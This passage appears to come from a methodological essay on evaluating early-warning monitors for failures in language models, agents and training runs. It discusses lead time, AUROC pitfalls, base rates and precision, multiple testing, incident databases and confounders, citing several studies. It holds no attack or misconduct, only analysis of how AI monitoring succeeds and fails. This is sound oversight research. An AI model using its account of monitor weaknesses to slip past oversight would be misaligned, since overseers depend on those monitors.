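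|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens |
| Llama | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens |
| Mistral | 99% | 26% | 17% | −108 tokens |

De Negri and colleagues define lead as the alarm minus the onset, so a negative number means an early warning. Apertus, for example, has a lead of −172. The table reverses the sign to match the definition used so far. Anyone who combines figures from several papers should first check which sign convention each one uses.

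On Apertus and Llama, the probes warned before most loops, much more often than random alarms did. On Mistral, they caught nearly every loop but usually only after it had begun. Early warnings need to be compared with random alarms because many loops begin late in an answer, which leaves plenty of room for an earlier alarm by chance. On Llama, random alarms came before the loop began in a third of the loops they caught, so a monitor with the same rate would be no better than chance at giving early warnings. None of six simpler rules, such as counting repeated phrases, gave early warnings much more often than random alarms.

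Even the successful probes had short lead times. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a lead of 172 tokens lasts less than two seconds, which is enough time for a program to intervene but not for a person. The warnings also became less frequent on prompts from two sources that the researchers had kept out of training. On those prompts, the share of early first alarms on Llama fell from 59 to 20 percent, compared with 14 percent for random alarms.

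The lead time depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers would accept. With a limit of 1 percent, the median alarm on Llama came 250 tokens after the onset. With a limit of 5 percent, it came 137 tokens before the onset, and with 10 percent, 368 tokens before. A lower threshold makes a monitor fire sooner on both failing and healthy answers, so a lead time means little without the false-alarm rate.

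The position of the onset matters as much. De Negri and colleagues put it at the start of the first loop, before any repetition is visible, and they point out that placing it later would make every alarm look earlier. Mistakes in marking the onset can have the same effect. On Apertus, the onsets marked by the language model and by the human reviewers differed by at least 256 tokens in 13 of 139 cases. In ten of those, the language model's onset was later, which could make an alarm inside the loop look like a warning.

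### Why equal scores hide different warnings

Researchers commonly rate a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All the basic probes in the table scored above 0.99, including the one on Mistral that usually fired too late. A rule based only on length, which flagged the last token of any answer that reached the limit, also scored above 0.99. On Apertus its AUROC was 0.999, although its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop began.

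To calculate the AUROC for whole answers, the researchers scored each answer by its highest score at any token. In a looping answer, that token is usually deep inside the loop. The AUROC doesn't take into account when the highest score occurs.

De Negri and colleagues demonstrated this by altering the scores of three probes on Apertus in two ways. Both alterations preserved the highest score in each answer, so each probe's AUROC didn't change. When they shuffled the scores within each answer, the first alarm came before the onset in 95 or 96 percent of the loops caught. When they kept only the highest score in each answer and reduced all the others to the minimum, the share was 1 or 2 percent. Neither version could work as a real monitor. Shuffling, for example, moves information from after the onset to before it.

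The same problem can affect medical software. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kamran and colleagues (2024) of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hospitals use to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 across all predictions, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment. Much of the software's apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from clinicians who already suspected it.

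A better approach is to choose a monitor by how it behaves before the onset. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by AUROC, but this ranking agreed only weakly with the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that each probe flagged on new answers. Ranking the probes by that share on the earlier data predicted their order on the new answers almost perfectly. A probe can also flag a large share of these tokens because it flags a large share of all tokens, so they compare this share with the share it flags further back. On Mistral the two shares were nearly equal, which suggests that the probes there had found no sign of the approaching loop.

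### Looking further ahead

Agents usually leave more time to intervene, because each step may take seconds or minutes. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads an agent's actions and their results after every step and estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within the next H steps. This prediction period, called the *horizon*, begins immediately. They trained a separate monitor for each horizon length and set its threshold so that about 10 percent of successful runs would raise an alarm.

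Huang and colleagues tested it on four collections of agent tasks: using websites (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), tasks that come with written instructions called skills (SkillsBench) and command-line work (TerminalBench). *Recall* is the share of failed runs in which an alarm came before the last step. They measure lead as the share of the run left after the alarm, and count a missed failure as zero.

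| Tasks | H = 3: recall, lead | Longest finite H: recall, lead | No limit on H: recall, lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51%, 4% | 55%, 10% (H = 9) | 66%, 40% |
| τ²-Bench | over 99%, 17% | 86%, 38% (H = 15) | 88%, 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74%, 6% | 55%, 33% (H = 32) | 70%, 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96%, 22% | 81%, 48% (H = 37) | 88%, 62% |

A longer horizon always brought earlier alarms. On three of the four collections, extending it from 3 steps to the longest finite value also made the monitor miss more failures. With a horizon of 3, training labels only the last few steps of a failed run as dangerous, while a horizon of 32 also labels many earlier steps, some of which look just like steps in successful runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that these noisier labels make it harder to set a good threshold. On WebArena, the fourth collection, recall rose along with lead time.

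Removing the limit gave the longest leads and recovered some of the lost recall. But an alarm then means only that the run will probably fail eventually. That is enough reason to stop an agent that is wasting money, but it doesn't much help someone who needs to know whether the next command is dangerous. The right horizon therefore depends on what people plan to do about an alarm.

Ranking the methods by recall alone would have been misleading. An older method that looks for unusual combinations of actions caught every failed run on three of the four collections, but its average lead was only 4 to 8 percent, or one to two steps in a 25-step run.

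### Signals that arrive only at the end

Some signals contain very little early information, whatever the horizon. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult research questions by searching the web. They asked five models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 at each step, and calculated several measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the models gave to each word. They then tested how well each signal separated runs with wrong final answers from runs with right ones.

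At the end of a run, stated confidence separated failed runs from successful ones well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded a mean of 0.60, and at 90 percent of the way all of them were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and combining five signals in one statistical model didn't beat stated confidence alone. Flagging every run with a stated confidence below 90 at the halfway point would have caught 96 percent of the failures, but the flagged runs would have failed only slightly more often than runs overall (64 percent compared with 62 percent).

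Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, 87 percent of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, and runs averaged more than eight. An agent's confidence at step 5 may be about a line of search that it drops at step 7. Before an agent's last change of direction, the correlation between its confidence and the correctness of its answer stayed below 0.15. Five steps after that change, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

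This explanation is plausible, though agents may also change direction more often early in a run, when they know less about the answer. Results from command-line tasks give the explanation some support. Agents changed course less often in those tasks, perhaps because their commands alter files and are harder to abandon, and the halfway AUROC for three models was between 0.66 and 0.78. The web research result therefore shouldn't be extended to all agents, or to monitors that use more than an agent's own uncertainty.

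A signal with no lead time can still be useful if the failure is reversible. Li and colleagues found that restarting a research task when the final confidence was low gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps. A wrong answer can be discarded if nobody has used it yet, but confidence at the last step wouldn't help the company with the coding agent, because deleting a database can't be undone.

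### Averaging only over the failures caught

Lead time is defined only for failures that raised an alarm, so an average over those failures leaves out the ones the monitor missed. Suppose monitor A catches 10 failures out of 100, each 30 minutes ahead, and monitor B catches 90, each 10 minutes ahead. A's average lead time is three times as long as B's if only the caught failures are included. If missed failures count as zero, the averages are 3 minutes for A and 9 for B.

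The share of early alarms can also mislead when it is calculated only from the failures a monitor caught. De Negri and colleagues tested one simple rule and a basic probe on Llama at a 1 percent false-alarm limit. The rule's first alarm was early in 21 percent of the loops it caught, compared with 18 percent for the probe. But the rule caught only 13 percent of all loops, while the probe caught 97 percent, so the rule warned early in about 3 percent of all loops and the probe in about 18 percent. They avoid this problem by considering the share of early alarms together with the share of failures caught, and by excluding from the comparison any monitor that misses more than a tenth of failures.

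Huang and colleagues count a miss as zero lead time, which gives a fairer average but still combines how often warnings come with how early they come. Across 100 failures, an average of 9 minutes could come from 90 warnings of 10 minutes or from 9 warnings of 100 minutes. If people need 5 minutes to act, the most informative figure is the share of all failures with an alarm at least 5 minutes before onset, which is 90 percent in the first case and 9 percent in the second.

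### Measuring from the end of the run

Agents often continue for a long time after the mistake that ruins a task. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked the button for the previous month instead of opening the list of years. It never recovered, and the run ended at the limit of 30 steps. The paper's monitor gave a risk score that first crossed the threshold at step 8, so the alarm had a lead time of 22 steps if measured from the end of the run, but none if measured from the mistake.

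Both numbers are correct, and 22 steps is the right one for someone who wants to save computing costs. But it doesn't show whether anyone could have prevented the mistake. If step 8 had deleted a database, the remaining 22 steps would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

Pan and colleagues therefore set the onset at the first serious error that the agent didn't later correct. They also used the onset to label the training data for their monitors. When they labelled every step of a failed run as failing, the monitors wrongly stopped 87 to 93 percent of successful runs. When they labelled only the steps from the onset on, the figure fell to about 28 percent at the same threshold. Part of the improvement probably comes from using one threshold for both, because labelling more steps as failing raises every risk estimate. But labelling every step as failing was also inaccurate, since the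 early steps of a failed run are often good.

Pan and colleagues credit a monitor only if it stops a failed run at or after the onset, so an alarm two steps before the onset counts as a miss, whereas PREWARN would count it as an early warning. With a limit of 20 percent on wrongly stopped runs, their best monitors detected about 44 percent of failures, but because of this scoring rule, none of those detections has a positive lead time.

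This kind of onset can also be identified only in hindsight, because nobody can tell that an error will go uncorrected until the run is over. Pan and colleagues had a language model read the finished runs to find the onset. In a check on 150 runs, the step it picked was within one step of a human's choice 80 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to train a monitor, but an error of a step or two could turn a short lead time from positive to negative.

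### Measuring in percent of the run

Runs differ in length, so researchers often put them on a common scale from 0 to 100 percent. For example, Li and colleagues report results at the halfway point, and Huang and colleagues divide lead time by the length of the run. But a monitor can't use this scale during a run because the final length is still unknown.

A monitor can also score better on this scale because of what happens after its alarm. If the alarm comes at step 10 and the run ends at step 20, the lead is 50 percent of the run. If the agent keeps struggling until step 100, the lead becomes 90 percent, although the monitor had the same information and gave the same warning.

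The scale matters less for the finding that early uncertainty predicts little than it would for a claim that it predicts well. But the halfway point of a run is known only after the run ends, so the halfway AUROC of 0.60 doesn't measure how well a live monitor would perform. Measuring that would need a fixed point that is known at the time, such as the tenth step or the tenth minute, and would include every run still going at that point, whether it later succeeded or failed. Lead times should also be in steps, tokens or minutes, because those are the units in which someone has to respond.

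## Counting the alarms that no failure followed

Even an alarm that comes long before a failure is useless if the monitor goes off just as often in runs that end well. Analysts can't check for this using logs of failed runs alone, because those logs give only P(sign | failure), and someone who receives an alarm needs P(failure | sign).

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analyses temperature records from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five colonies were infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The best warning sign was a steady fall in a hive's average temperature. With readings every 20 minutes, an alarm based on this sign went off in all five hives that collapsed, but also in all five that survived, because healthy hives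 cool down in autumn too. An investigator with records of only the collapsed colonies would have missed these false alarms and thought the alarm was perfect.

### The two-by-two table

To find out what an alarm is worth, an investigator has to sort all the runs by whether there was an alarm and whether there was a failure. In the invented case of the coding agent, with a burst of tool errors as the alarm, the 1,000 runs divide like this:

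| | Deletion | No deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of errors | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| No burst | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 19 | 981 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of failures with an alarm, is 9/19, or 47 percent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of healthy runs with an alarm, 171/981, or 17 percent. *Precision* is the share of alarms that were followed by a failure, 9/180, or 5 percent. The logs of the failed runs fill only the first column, which is enough to calculate recall but not the false-alarm rate or precision.

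Some people use "false-alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, which is 171/180, or 95 percent. Both figures describe the same monitor, so anyone quoting a false-alarm rate should say what it is a share of.

Precision can also be calculated from the other three rates. Call the recall r, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate b. Out of N runs, bN fail and rbN of those raise an alarm. The other (1 − b)N runs are healthy, and f(1 − b)N of those raise an alarm. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives Bayes' rule:

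precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

For the agent this is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.171), or 5 percent again. The rule is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the number of failures for each healthy run:

odds of failure after an alarm = odds of failure before it × r/f

The ratio r/f measures how much an alarm should change the estimated odds of failure. It is about 2.7 for the burst of errors. For an alarm that goes off in every run, failed or healthy, it is 1, so the alarm doesn't help predict failure even though its recall is 100 percent.

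Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, recommends judging warnings in the same way. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004), she describes a signal's quality by its rates of false alarms and missed failures, and combines these with the base rate to get the probability of an accident.

### Predicting failed training runs

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the base rate matters. The study tested whether language models and simpler methods can forecast how a model's training will go. Its benchmark, TEA LEAVES, uses the logs of real training runs. One part of the study tested whether a monitor could recognise a run that was going to fail.

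They identified 358 runs whose measurements showed a failure, such as a collapse in the model's reward or a jump in its error from which it never recovered. They drew 100 from the 171 that had enough data before the failure, and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source that logged the same kind of measurement, for 300 runs in all.

In one test, the monitor saw a stretch of the log covering 10 percent of the run's planned length and ending some way before the failure. For the matched healthy runs it saw the same stretch, so it couldn't tell them apart by how far training had progressed. The AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, fell as the warning had to come earlier:

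| Monitor | 2% of the run ahead | 5% ahead | 10% ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| LC-PFN | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Boosted trees are a statistical model that combines many small decision trees, trained here on summary statistics of the log. LC-PFN extrapolates the curve using no other information about the run. Performance differed between types of failure, which the overall scores do not show. For reward collapses, the trees' AUROC fell from 0.81 at the moment of failure to 0.53 when the warning had to come 30 percent of the run's length earlier.

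A second test was closer to real monitoring. Each monitor checked a run at up to four points, using everything logged up to then, and could raise one alarm. Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds on runs from other sources, to allow false alarms in one in five healthy runs. The boosted trees did best, raising an alarm in 41 percent of the failed runs (95 percent interval 32 to 51) and 20.5 percent of the healthy ones. Language models with full information about the run raised alarms in 22 to 36 percent of the failed runs.

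In the study, therefore, 41 of the 100 failed runs and 41 of the 200 healthy runs raised an alarm, which is a precision of 50 percent. But failures made up a third of the runs only because the researchers chose two healthy runs for each failed one. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on that choice, since each is calculated within one column of the table. Precision does. If the two rates stayed the same, 1,000 runs with other base rates would give these results:

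| Base rate | Alarms | Alarms followed by a failure | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (the study) | 273 | 137 | 50% |
| 10% | 226 | 41 | 18% |
| 2% | 209 | 8 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 205 | 0.4 | 0.2% |

An alarm doubles the odds of failure, because r/f is 0.41/0.205, or 2. At a base rate of 2 percent, the odds rise from 1:49 to 2:49, which is a precision of about 3.9 percent. Even with the favourable ends of both statistical intervals, the precision would be only about 6.5 percent. The 2 percent is an illustration, as the study doesn't estimate how often training runs fail in general. A monitor that gives probabilities instead of alarms needs a similar correction when the base rate changes.

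Stopping every run that raised an alarm would have been a bad policy, even with the study's high share of failed runs. Stopping at the trees' alarms would have saved an average of 20 percent of the planned training per failed run and cut off 17 percent per healthy run. For 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, that would avoid 20 runs' worth of training in the failed runs but cancel 34 runs' worth in the healthy ones. If 2 percent of 1,000 runs failed, it would avoid 4 runs' worth and cancel 167.

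### A threshold that read the label

One simple rule, which raised an alarm when the KL divergence passed a threshold, caught 51 percent of failures. That was more than the trees caught, but Zhao and colleagues left the rule out of their comparison. KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of a reference model, and the researchers had used a sharp rise in it to label 38 of the 100 failures.

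For those 38 runs, the rule was partly predicting a quantity from itself. A moderate rise in KL divergence could be a real warning of a larger one, and an engineer might want an alarm for it. But the rule's score can't be compared with the scores of monitors that used a different sign, and it is weak evidence of how well the rule predicts failures defined in another way. The same problem arises if an investigator defines an agent's failure as "more than 50 tool errors" and then finds that tool errors predict failure. An investigator should check that the sign and the definition of failure don't share a measurement, or report the results separately for the failures that the measurement didn't define.

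### The prosecutor's fallacy

Confusing P(sign | failure) with P(failure | sign) resembles a well-known courtroom mistake. Suppose one innocent person in 10,000 would match the DNA found at a crime scene. A prosecutor reverses the probability by saying that a man who matches has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being innocent. In a city of a million people, about 100 innocent people would match, and if the police found the man by searching a database of the whole city, he could easily be one of them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes the general point that, in mass screening, if the number of real targets stays the same, the probability that a flagged person is a target falls towards zero as more people are screened.

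In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) found a version of this fallacy in ecology. Some ecologists believe that a system approaching a sudden collapse recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Its measurements should then vary more widely (higher variance), and each should resemble the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation). Researchers often tested this theory on historical records of lakes, fisheries or climates that had collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings asked what would happen if they selected collapsed systems and the theory was false.

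They simulated a stable population that nothing was pushing towards collapse, though a run of bad luck could still wipe it out. They kept only the simulations that ended in collapse, and measured variance and autocorrelation over a moving window in the period before each one. They summarised the trend with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a quantity always rises and −1 if it always falls. Tau tended to be positive among the collapsed populations, which looked like a warning sign even though the collapses were due to chance alone.

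John Drake, another ecologist, suggested that this result might be good news, since the pattern could perhaps be used to forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* with simulations of a system that has only one stable state and so can't collapse into another. They selected the few hundred cases in which the system had drifted unusually far from that state and found the same rising variance and autocorrelation, so the pattern appears whether or not a system is at risk. A large chance excursion consists of many steps in the same direction, which raises autocorrelation, and covers an unusual distance, which raises variance.

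The pattern may still carry some information, because a population that has already fallen most of the way is presumably more likely to die out than one that hasn't. But large excursions happen quickly once they start, so any warning would be short. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show such signals without ever going through a sudden transition. In the bee study, rising variance had an AUROC of only 0.32 in the daily temperature records, so it was usually stronger in the hives that survived.

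Training runs can mislead an investigator in the same way. The log of a failed run may show a spike in its error before the failure. Healthy runs also have spikes and then recover, but investigators rarely search those logs for warning signs. In the TEA LEAVES test, a rule that raised an alarm at such spikes caught only 17 percent of failures.

### Looking many times

A monitor that checks a run repeatedly has many chances to be wrong. If each check of a healthy run has a probability p of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in T checks is

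f = 1 − (1 − p)^T

This is the formula used earlier for random alarms over the tokens of an answer. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per step would raise at least one false alarm in 39 percent of healthy 50-step runs and 87 percent of healthy 200-step runs. To keep that share at 5 percent for 50-step runs, the per-step rate p would have to be about 0.1 percent.

Successive steps usually resemble each other, so a monitor that raises no alarm at one step will probably raise none at the next. This makes the true false-alarm rate per run lower than the formula gives. Whatever the correlation, that rate can't exceed T × p. It is safest to measure it directly by running the monitor on complete healthy runs and counting how many raise an alarm at any point. Zhao and colleagues set their limit of one in five for whole runs, so it already allowed for the repeated checks.

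A rate per run also depends on how long the runs are, and some systems, such as an always-on customer service agent, run indefinitely. For these, a better measure is the *mean time between false alarms*. If a monitor checks once a minute with p = 0.1 percent, it will raise a false alarm about every 1,000 minutes, or 17 hours. One engineer could handle that. But a company running the same monitor on each of 1,200 simultaneous agents, about as many as used the main message board in July 2026, would get a false alarm about every 50 seconds.

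Counting alarms one by one can exaggerate the burden of false alarms when a single disturbance sets off twenty in a few minutes. An investigator can group alarms that come within, say, ten minutes of each other into one episode, as long as they group true alarms the same way.

### Searching many candidate signs

An investigator with a rich log will usually examine many possible signs, such as errors, retries, pauses, unusual words and changes of plan. Each extra candidate is another chance to find a pattern that isn't there. Suppose the investigator tests 40 signs that have nothing to do with the failure, and accepts a sign if an association at least as strong as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. On average, two will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87 percent.

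Testing even a few indicators raises the chance of a false positive. *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* reports that population size became more variable about one generation before collapse, compared with a control group that didn't collapse. The researchers caution that this was one of three indicators they tested. Three independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 14 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

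The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 candidate signs, the threshold falls from 5 percent to 0.125 percent. The chance of accepting even one false sign is then at most 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent. But the correction may reject real signs when there are few failures.

A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false signs among those accepted. The investigator chooses a limit Q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which

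p-value number k ≤ (k/m) × Q

A p-value is the probability of an association at least this strong if the sign had nothing to do with the failure. The method ranks the signs from the smallest p-value to the largest and passes every sign up to the last one that meets its limit. With 40 candidates and a target false discovery rate (Q) of 10 percent, the limits for the first four are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 percent. If the four smallest p-values are 0.04, 0.3, 0.6 and 3 percent, and none of the rest meets its limit, the first three signs pass. Only the first would pass Bonferroni's test. The method suits an early search, when a few false leads are acceptable because someone will check them later. Its guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

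The share of accepted signs that are real is a kind of precision, calculated over candidate signs instead of runs. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* also makes this connection. If 2 of the 40 candidates are real and the test finds a real one 80 percent of the time, the investigator can expect to accept 1.6 real signs and 1.9 false ones at the usual 5 percent significance level, so more than half of the accepted signs would be false.

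All these corrections require a count of every rule considered, which is hard to get. Someone who tries three thresholds, four window widths and ten signs has tried 120 rules, even if the final report mentions one. A person reading a log may consider and discard dozens of ideas without noticing. If software does the search, the investigator can shuffle the labels "failed" and "healthy" among comparable runs, repeat the whole search, and record the best rule's score. After 1,000 shuffles, the investigator knows how well the best rule tends to score when the signs are unrelated to failure. If a human or a language model thought of the signs after reading the failed run, they can be tested only on new cases.

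### Finding the missing denominator

To calculate precision, the investigator needs the second column of the table, the runs in which nothing went wrong, but a random sample of them is enough. In the invented case, the investigator could check 200 of the 981 healthy runs for bursts of errors. If 35 had them, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 17.5 percent, give or take about 5 points. The rule for recognising a burst has to be the same as for the failed runs. For a system that runs continuously, randomly chosen quiet periods as long as the warning window can replace healthy runs.

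Even if the sample contains no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be above zero. With n healthy runs and no alarm, the upper limit of the 95 percent interval is roughly 3/n, so a hundred such runs are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. If the failure occurs in one run in a thousand, a monitor with that rate would have a precision of only about 3 percent, even if it caught every failure.

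Companies can make the count much easier by keeping every alert, including those that staff dismissed. The record should include the time, the reason for closing the alert and what happened to the system afterwards, since a dismissed alert may turn out to have been right. Reading the false alarms can also improve a monitor. Zhao and colleagues classified the reasons given for 90 alarms in the training study. The run's configuration appeared in the reasons for 77 percent of the false alarms, compared with 50 percent of the correct early ones. The shape of the curve appeared more often in the reasons for the correct alarms.

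Alerts that led to a successful response are harder to classify. Paté-Cornell points out that when people recognise a signal and act in time, the accident they avert is rarely visible. Counting such an alert as false would penalise a monitor for being useful. Suppose a company has 50 alerts, of which 5 were followed by a failure, 35 by nothing, and 10 by an intervention after which nothing happened. Precision is 10 percent if none of the interventions was needed and 30 percent if all of them were. The company should report both figures unless it can find out what would have happened without the interventions.

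Near misses can help when failures are too rare to count. Paté-Cornell's students studied an airliner whose wing flaps sometimes dropped on one side in flight because of maintenance errors. No accident had resulted, apparently because the flaps had never dropped at a critical moment. The students calculated the probability of a drop during takeoff, landing or bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure.

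But near misses have to be common enough to give a stable rate. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a colleague estimated the risk of losing a space shuttle through its heat-shield tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, partly from the number of poorly bonded tiles that technicians had found. A NASA contractor later counted tiles lost in flight instead. Only one tile had been lost in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it rose back to about 1 in 1,000.

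### What incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents contain almost no cases in which no failure followed. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's monitor scans news media for reports of harm, while the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept submissions from the public. People don't submit reports of a chatbot answering a question correctly, and the databases don't record how many times anyone used each system.

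The first column is incomplete too. The OECD counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database also includes near harms, and there is no agreement on whether to count a recurring failure once or each time it happens. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses. Operators' own monitoring also misses some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents.

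A rise in the number of entries in an incident database could mean that systems are failing more often, that more people are using them, or that journalists are paying more attention. If one model has 30 entries and another has 10, the first may still be safer if people used it ten times as much. Even if a warning sign appears in 80 percent of the entries, the database doesn't show how often that sign appears when nothing goes wrong.

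Analysts can sometimes estimate the missing numbers from other sources. In the 1990s, Paté-Cornell's group used anonymous reports by Australian anaesthetists, which included 80 cases of a disconnected breathing circuit. The group estimated that anaesthetists reported about 10 percent of such events, which gives a total of 800, and calculated a probability of 7.2 per 10,000 operations. These figures imply about 1.1 million operations. A developer that knows how many tasks its agents completed could make the same kind of estimate. But the result depends on the reporting rate. If anaesthetists had reported only 5 percent of disconnections, the estimated probability would double. Bagian's experience with close calls at the Department of Veterans Affairs shows how much reporting can change when an organization changes what it asks for.

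Even without a denominator, a database can show that a type of failure happens, which may be enough to refute a claim that it can't. It can also suggest signs to look for in a company's private logs. Sidhu and colleagues mention studies that used databases to find recurring types of harm and to compare real incidents with the risks developers had anticipated. These uses don't require a failure rate, but they are still biased toward the dramatic cases that the media prefer to cover.

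### When many false alarms are worth it

Someone could reply that low precision doesn't matter if the failure is terrible enough. People put up with smoke alarms that go off when they burn the toast. This is a reasonable argument, and it can be made exact. Suppose that responding to an alarm costs C, whether or not it is true, and that a response prevents a failure that would cost L. If the probability of failure is P, responding is worthwhile when P × L > C, that is, when

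P > C/L

If the response works only some of the time, L has to be multiplied by the share of failures it prevents.

For the coding agent, P is 5 percent after a burst of errors and 1.2 percent without one. If stopping a run to check it costs $2,000 and a deletion costs $100,000, C/L is 2 percent. Over 1,000 runs, never stopping one would cost $1.9 million in deletions, and checking all of them would cost $2 million. Checking only the 180 runs with a burst would cost $360,000, and the ten deletions that no burst preceded would cost another $1 million, for a total of $1.36 million. This last policy would cost the least, even though 95 percent of its alarms would be false.

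Checking only the runs that raise an alarm makes sense in this example because C/L lies between 1.2 and 5 percent. If a check cost $6,000, nobody should respond to the alarm. If it cost $500, the company should check every run, alarm or no alarm. People who argue from high stakes often overlook this last case. As the possible loss grows, it justifies responding to weaker alarms, and eventually taking a precaution on every run, such as removing the agent's permission to delete the database. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could still be useful to beekeepers, which may be right if treatment is cheap. But a beekeeper who followed the alarm in the 20-minute data would have treated all ten hives, so the alarm could have helped only in deciding when to treat them.

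The case for tolerating false alarms is strongest when the catastrophe is very rare and the monitor is very good. If the catastrophe occurs in one run in 100,000, a monitor with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate will raise about 1,100 alarms for each catastrophe it catches. At $1,000 per response, that is $1.1 million to prevent a loss of, say, $10 million. But whether the responses are worth the money depends on a base rate that nobody can measure well. If the true rate is one in 10 million, the cost per catastrophe caught rises to more than $110 million.

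The calculation also assumes that people keep responding. Paté-Cornell warns that people may switch off an alarm that is too sensitive, and her model of warning systems includes the effect of past false alarms on the response. If a monitor catches 90 percent of failures but staff act on only one alarm in five, it will prevent at most 18 percent of failures. A quieter monitor that catches 60 percent could prevent 54 percent if staff act on nine alarms in ten. Responding can also be dangerous, as in a mass evacuation.

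Choosing C and L requires a value judgement that can't be derived from the logs. Boettiger and Hastings, in *Early warning signals of population collapse*, argue that policymakers have to weigh false alarms against missed failures, and that researchers must first measure the risk of each. An investigator should therefore report recall and the false-alarm rate at several thresholds, so that the people who bear the consequences can choose a threshold.

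A second check that takes little compute can often reduce the number of false alarms that reach a person. At a base rate of 2 percent, the boosted trees from the training study raise 209 alarms per 1,000 runs. In a hypothetical setup, each alarm only pauses the run while another program examines it, and this program flags 80 percent of the runs that are going to fail and 5 percent of the healthy ones. If its errors are unrelated to those of the trees, about 17 alarms will remain, and 6 or 7 of them will be true. Precision rises from 4 to about 40 percent, while recall falls from 41 to 33 percent.

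## Choosing comparison cases and removing confounders

A warning sign can appear early and raise few false alarms, yet carry no information about the particular run it appears in. If hard tasks produce more tool errors than easy ones, and agents also fail hard tasks more often, failed runs will contain more errors on average, even when errors make no difference to the outcome among runs of the same task. Task difficulty is a confounder here, as the wrong configuration file was in the invented case.

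The remedy is to work out which other factors matter, then compare failed runs with successful runs that are similar on those factors.

### What else differs between failed and successful runs

A long run can look like a sign of failure or of success, depending on which runs are compared. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that the failed runs of three coding agents were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer on average than the successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) covers 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 software bugs. For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones. But when runs on the same bug were compared across agents, the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 bugs. Harder bugs take every agent more steps and also produce more failures, so length partly measures difficulty. Comparing runs on the same bug removes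 that confounder but introduces another, because the successful and failed runs then come from different agents.

Model version can confound a comparison in the same way. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyses 143,209 runs and finds that the choice of model, surrounding software and effort setting systematically changes how an agent works, even between agents with nearly the same results. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing code fixed fewer bugs, and suggest that a monitor could flag premature editing. But each agent behaved much the same on every bug. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and fixed 15 percent of the bugs, while Claude 4 Sonnet, in one of its setups, waited nine or ten steps and fixed 70 percent. An alarm for early editing would go off on nearly every run by Claude 3 Opus,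 including the successful ones, and might only identify the weaker model, which an engineer can read from the configuration.

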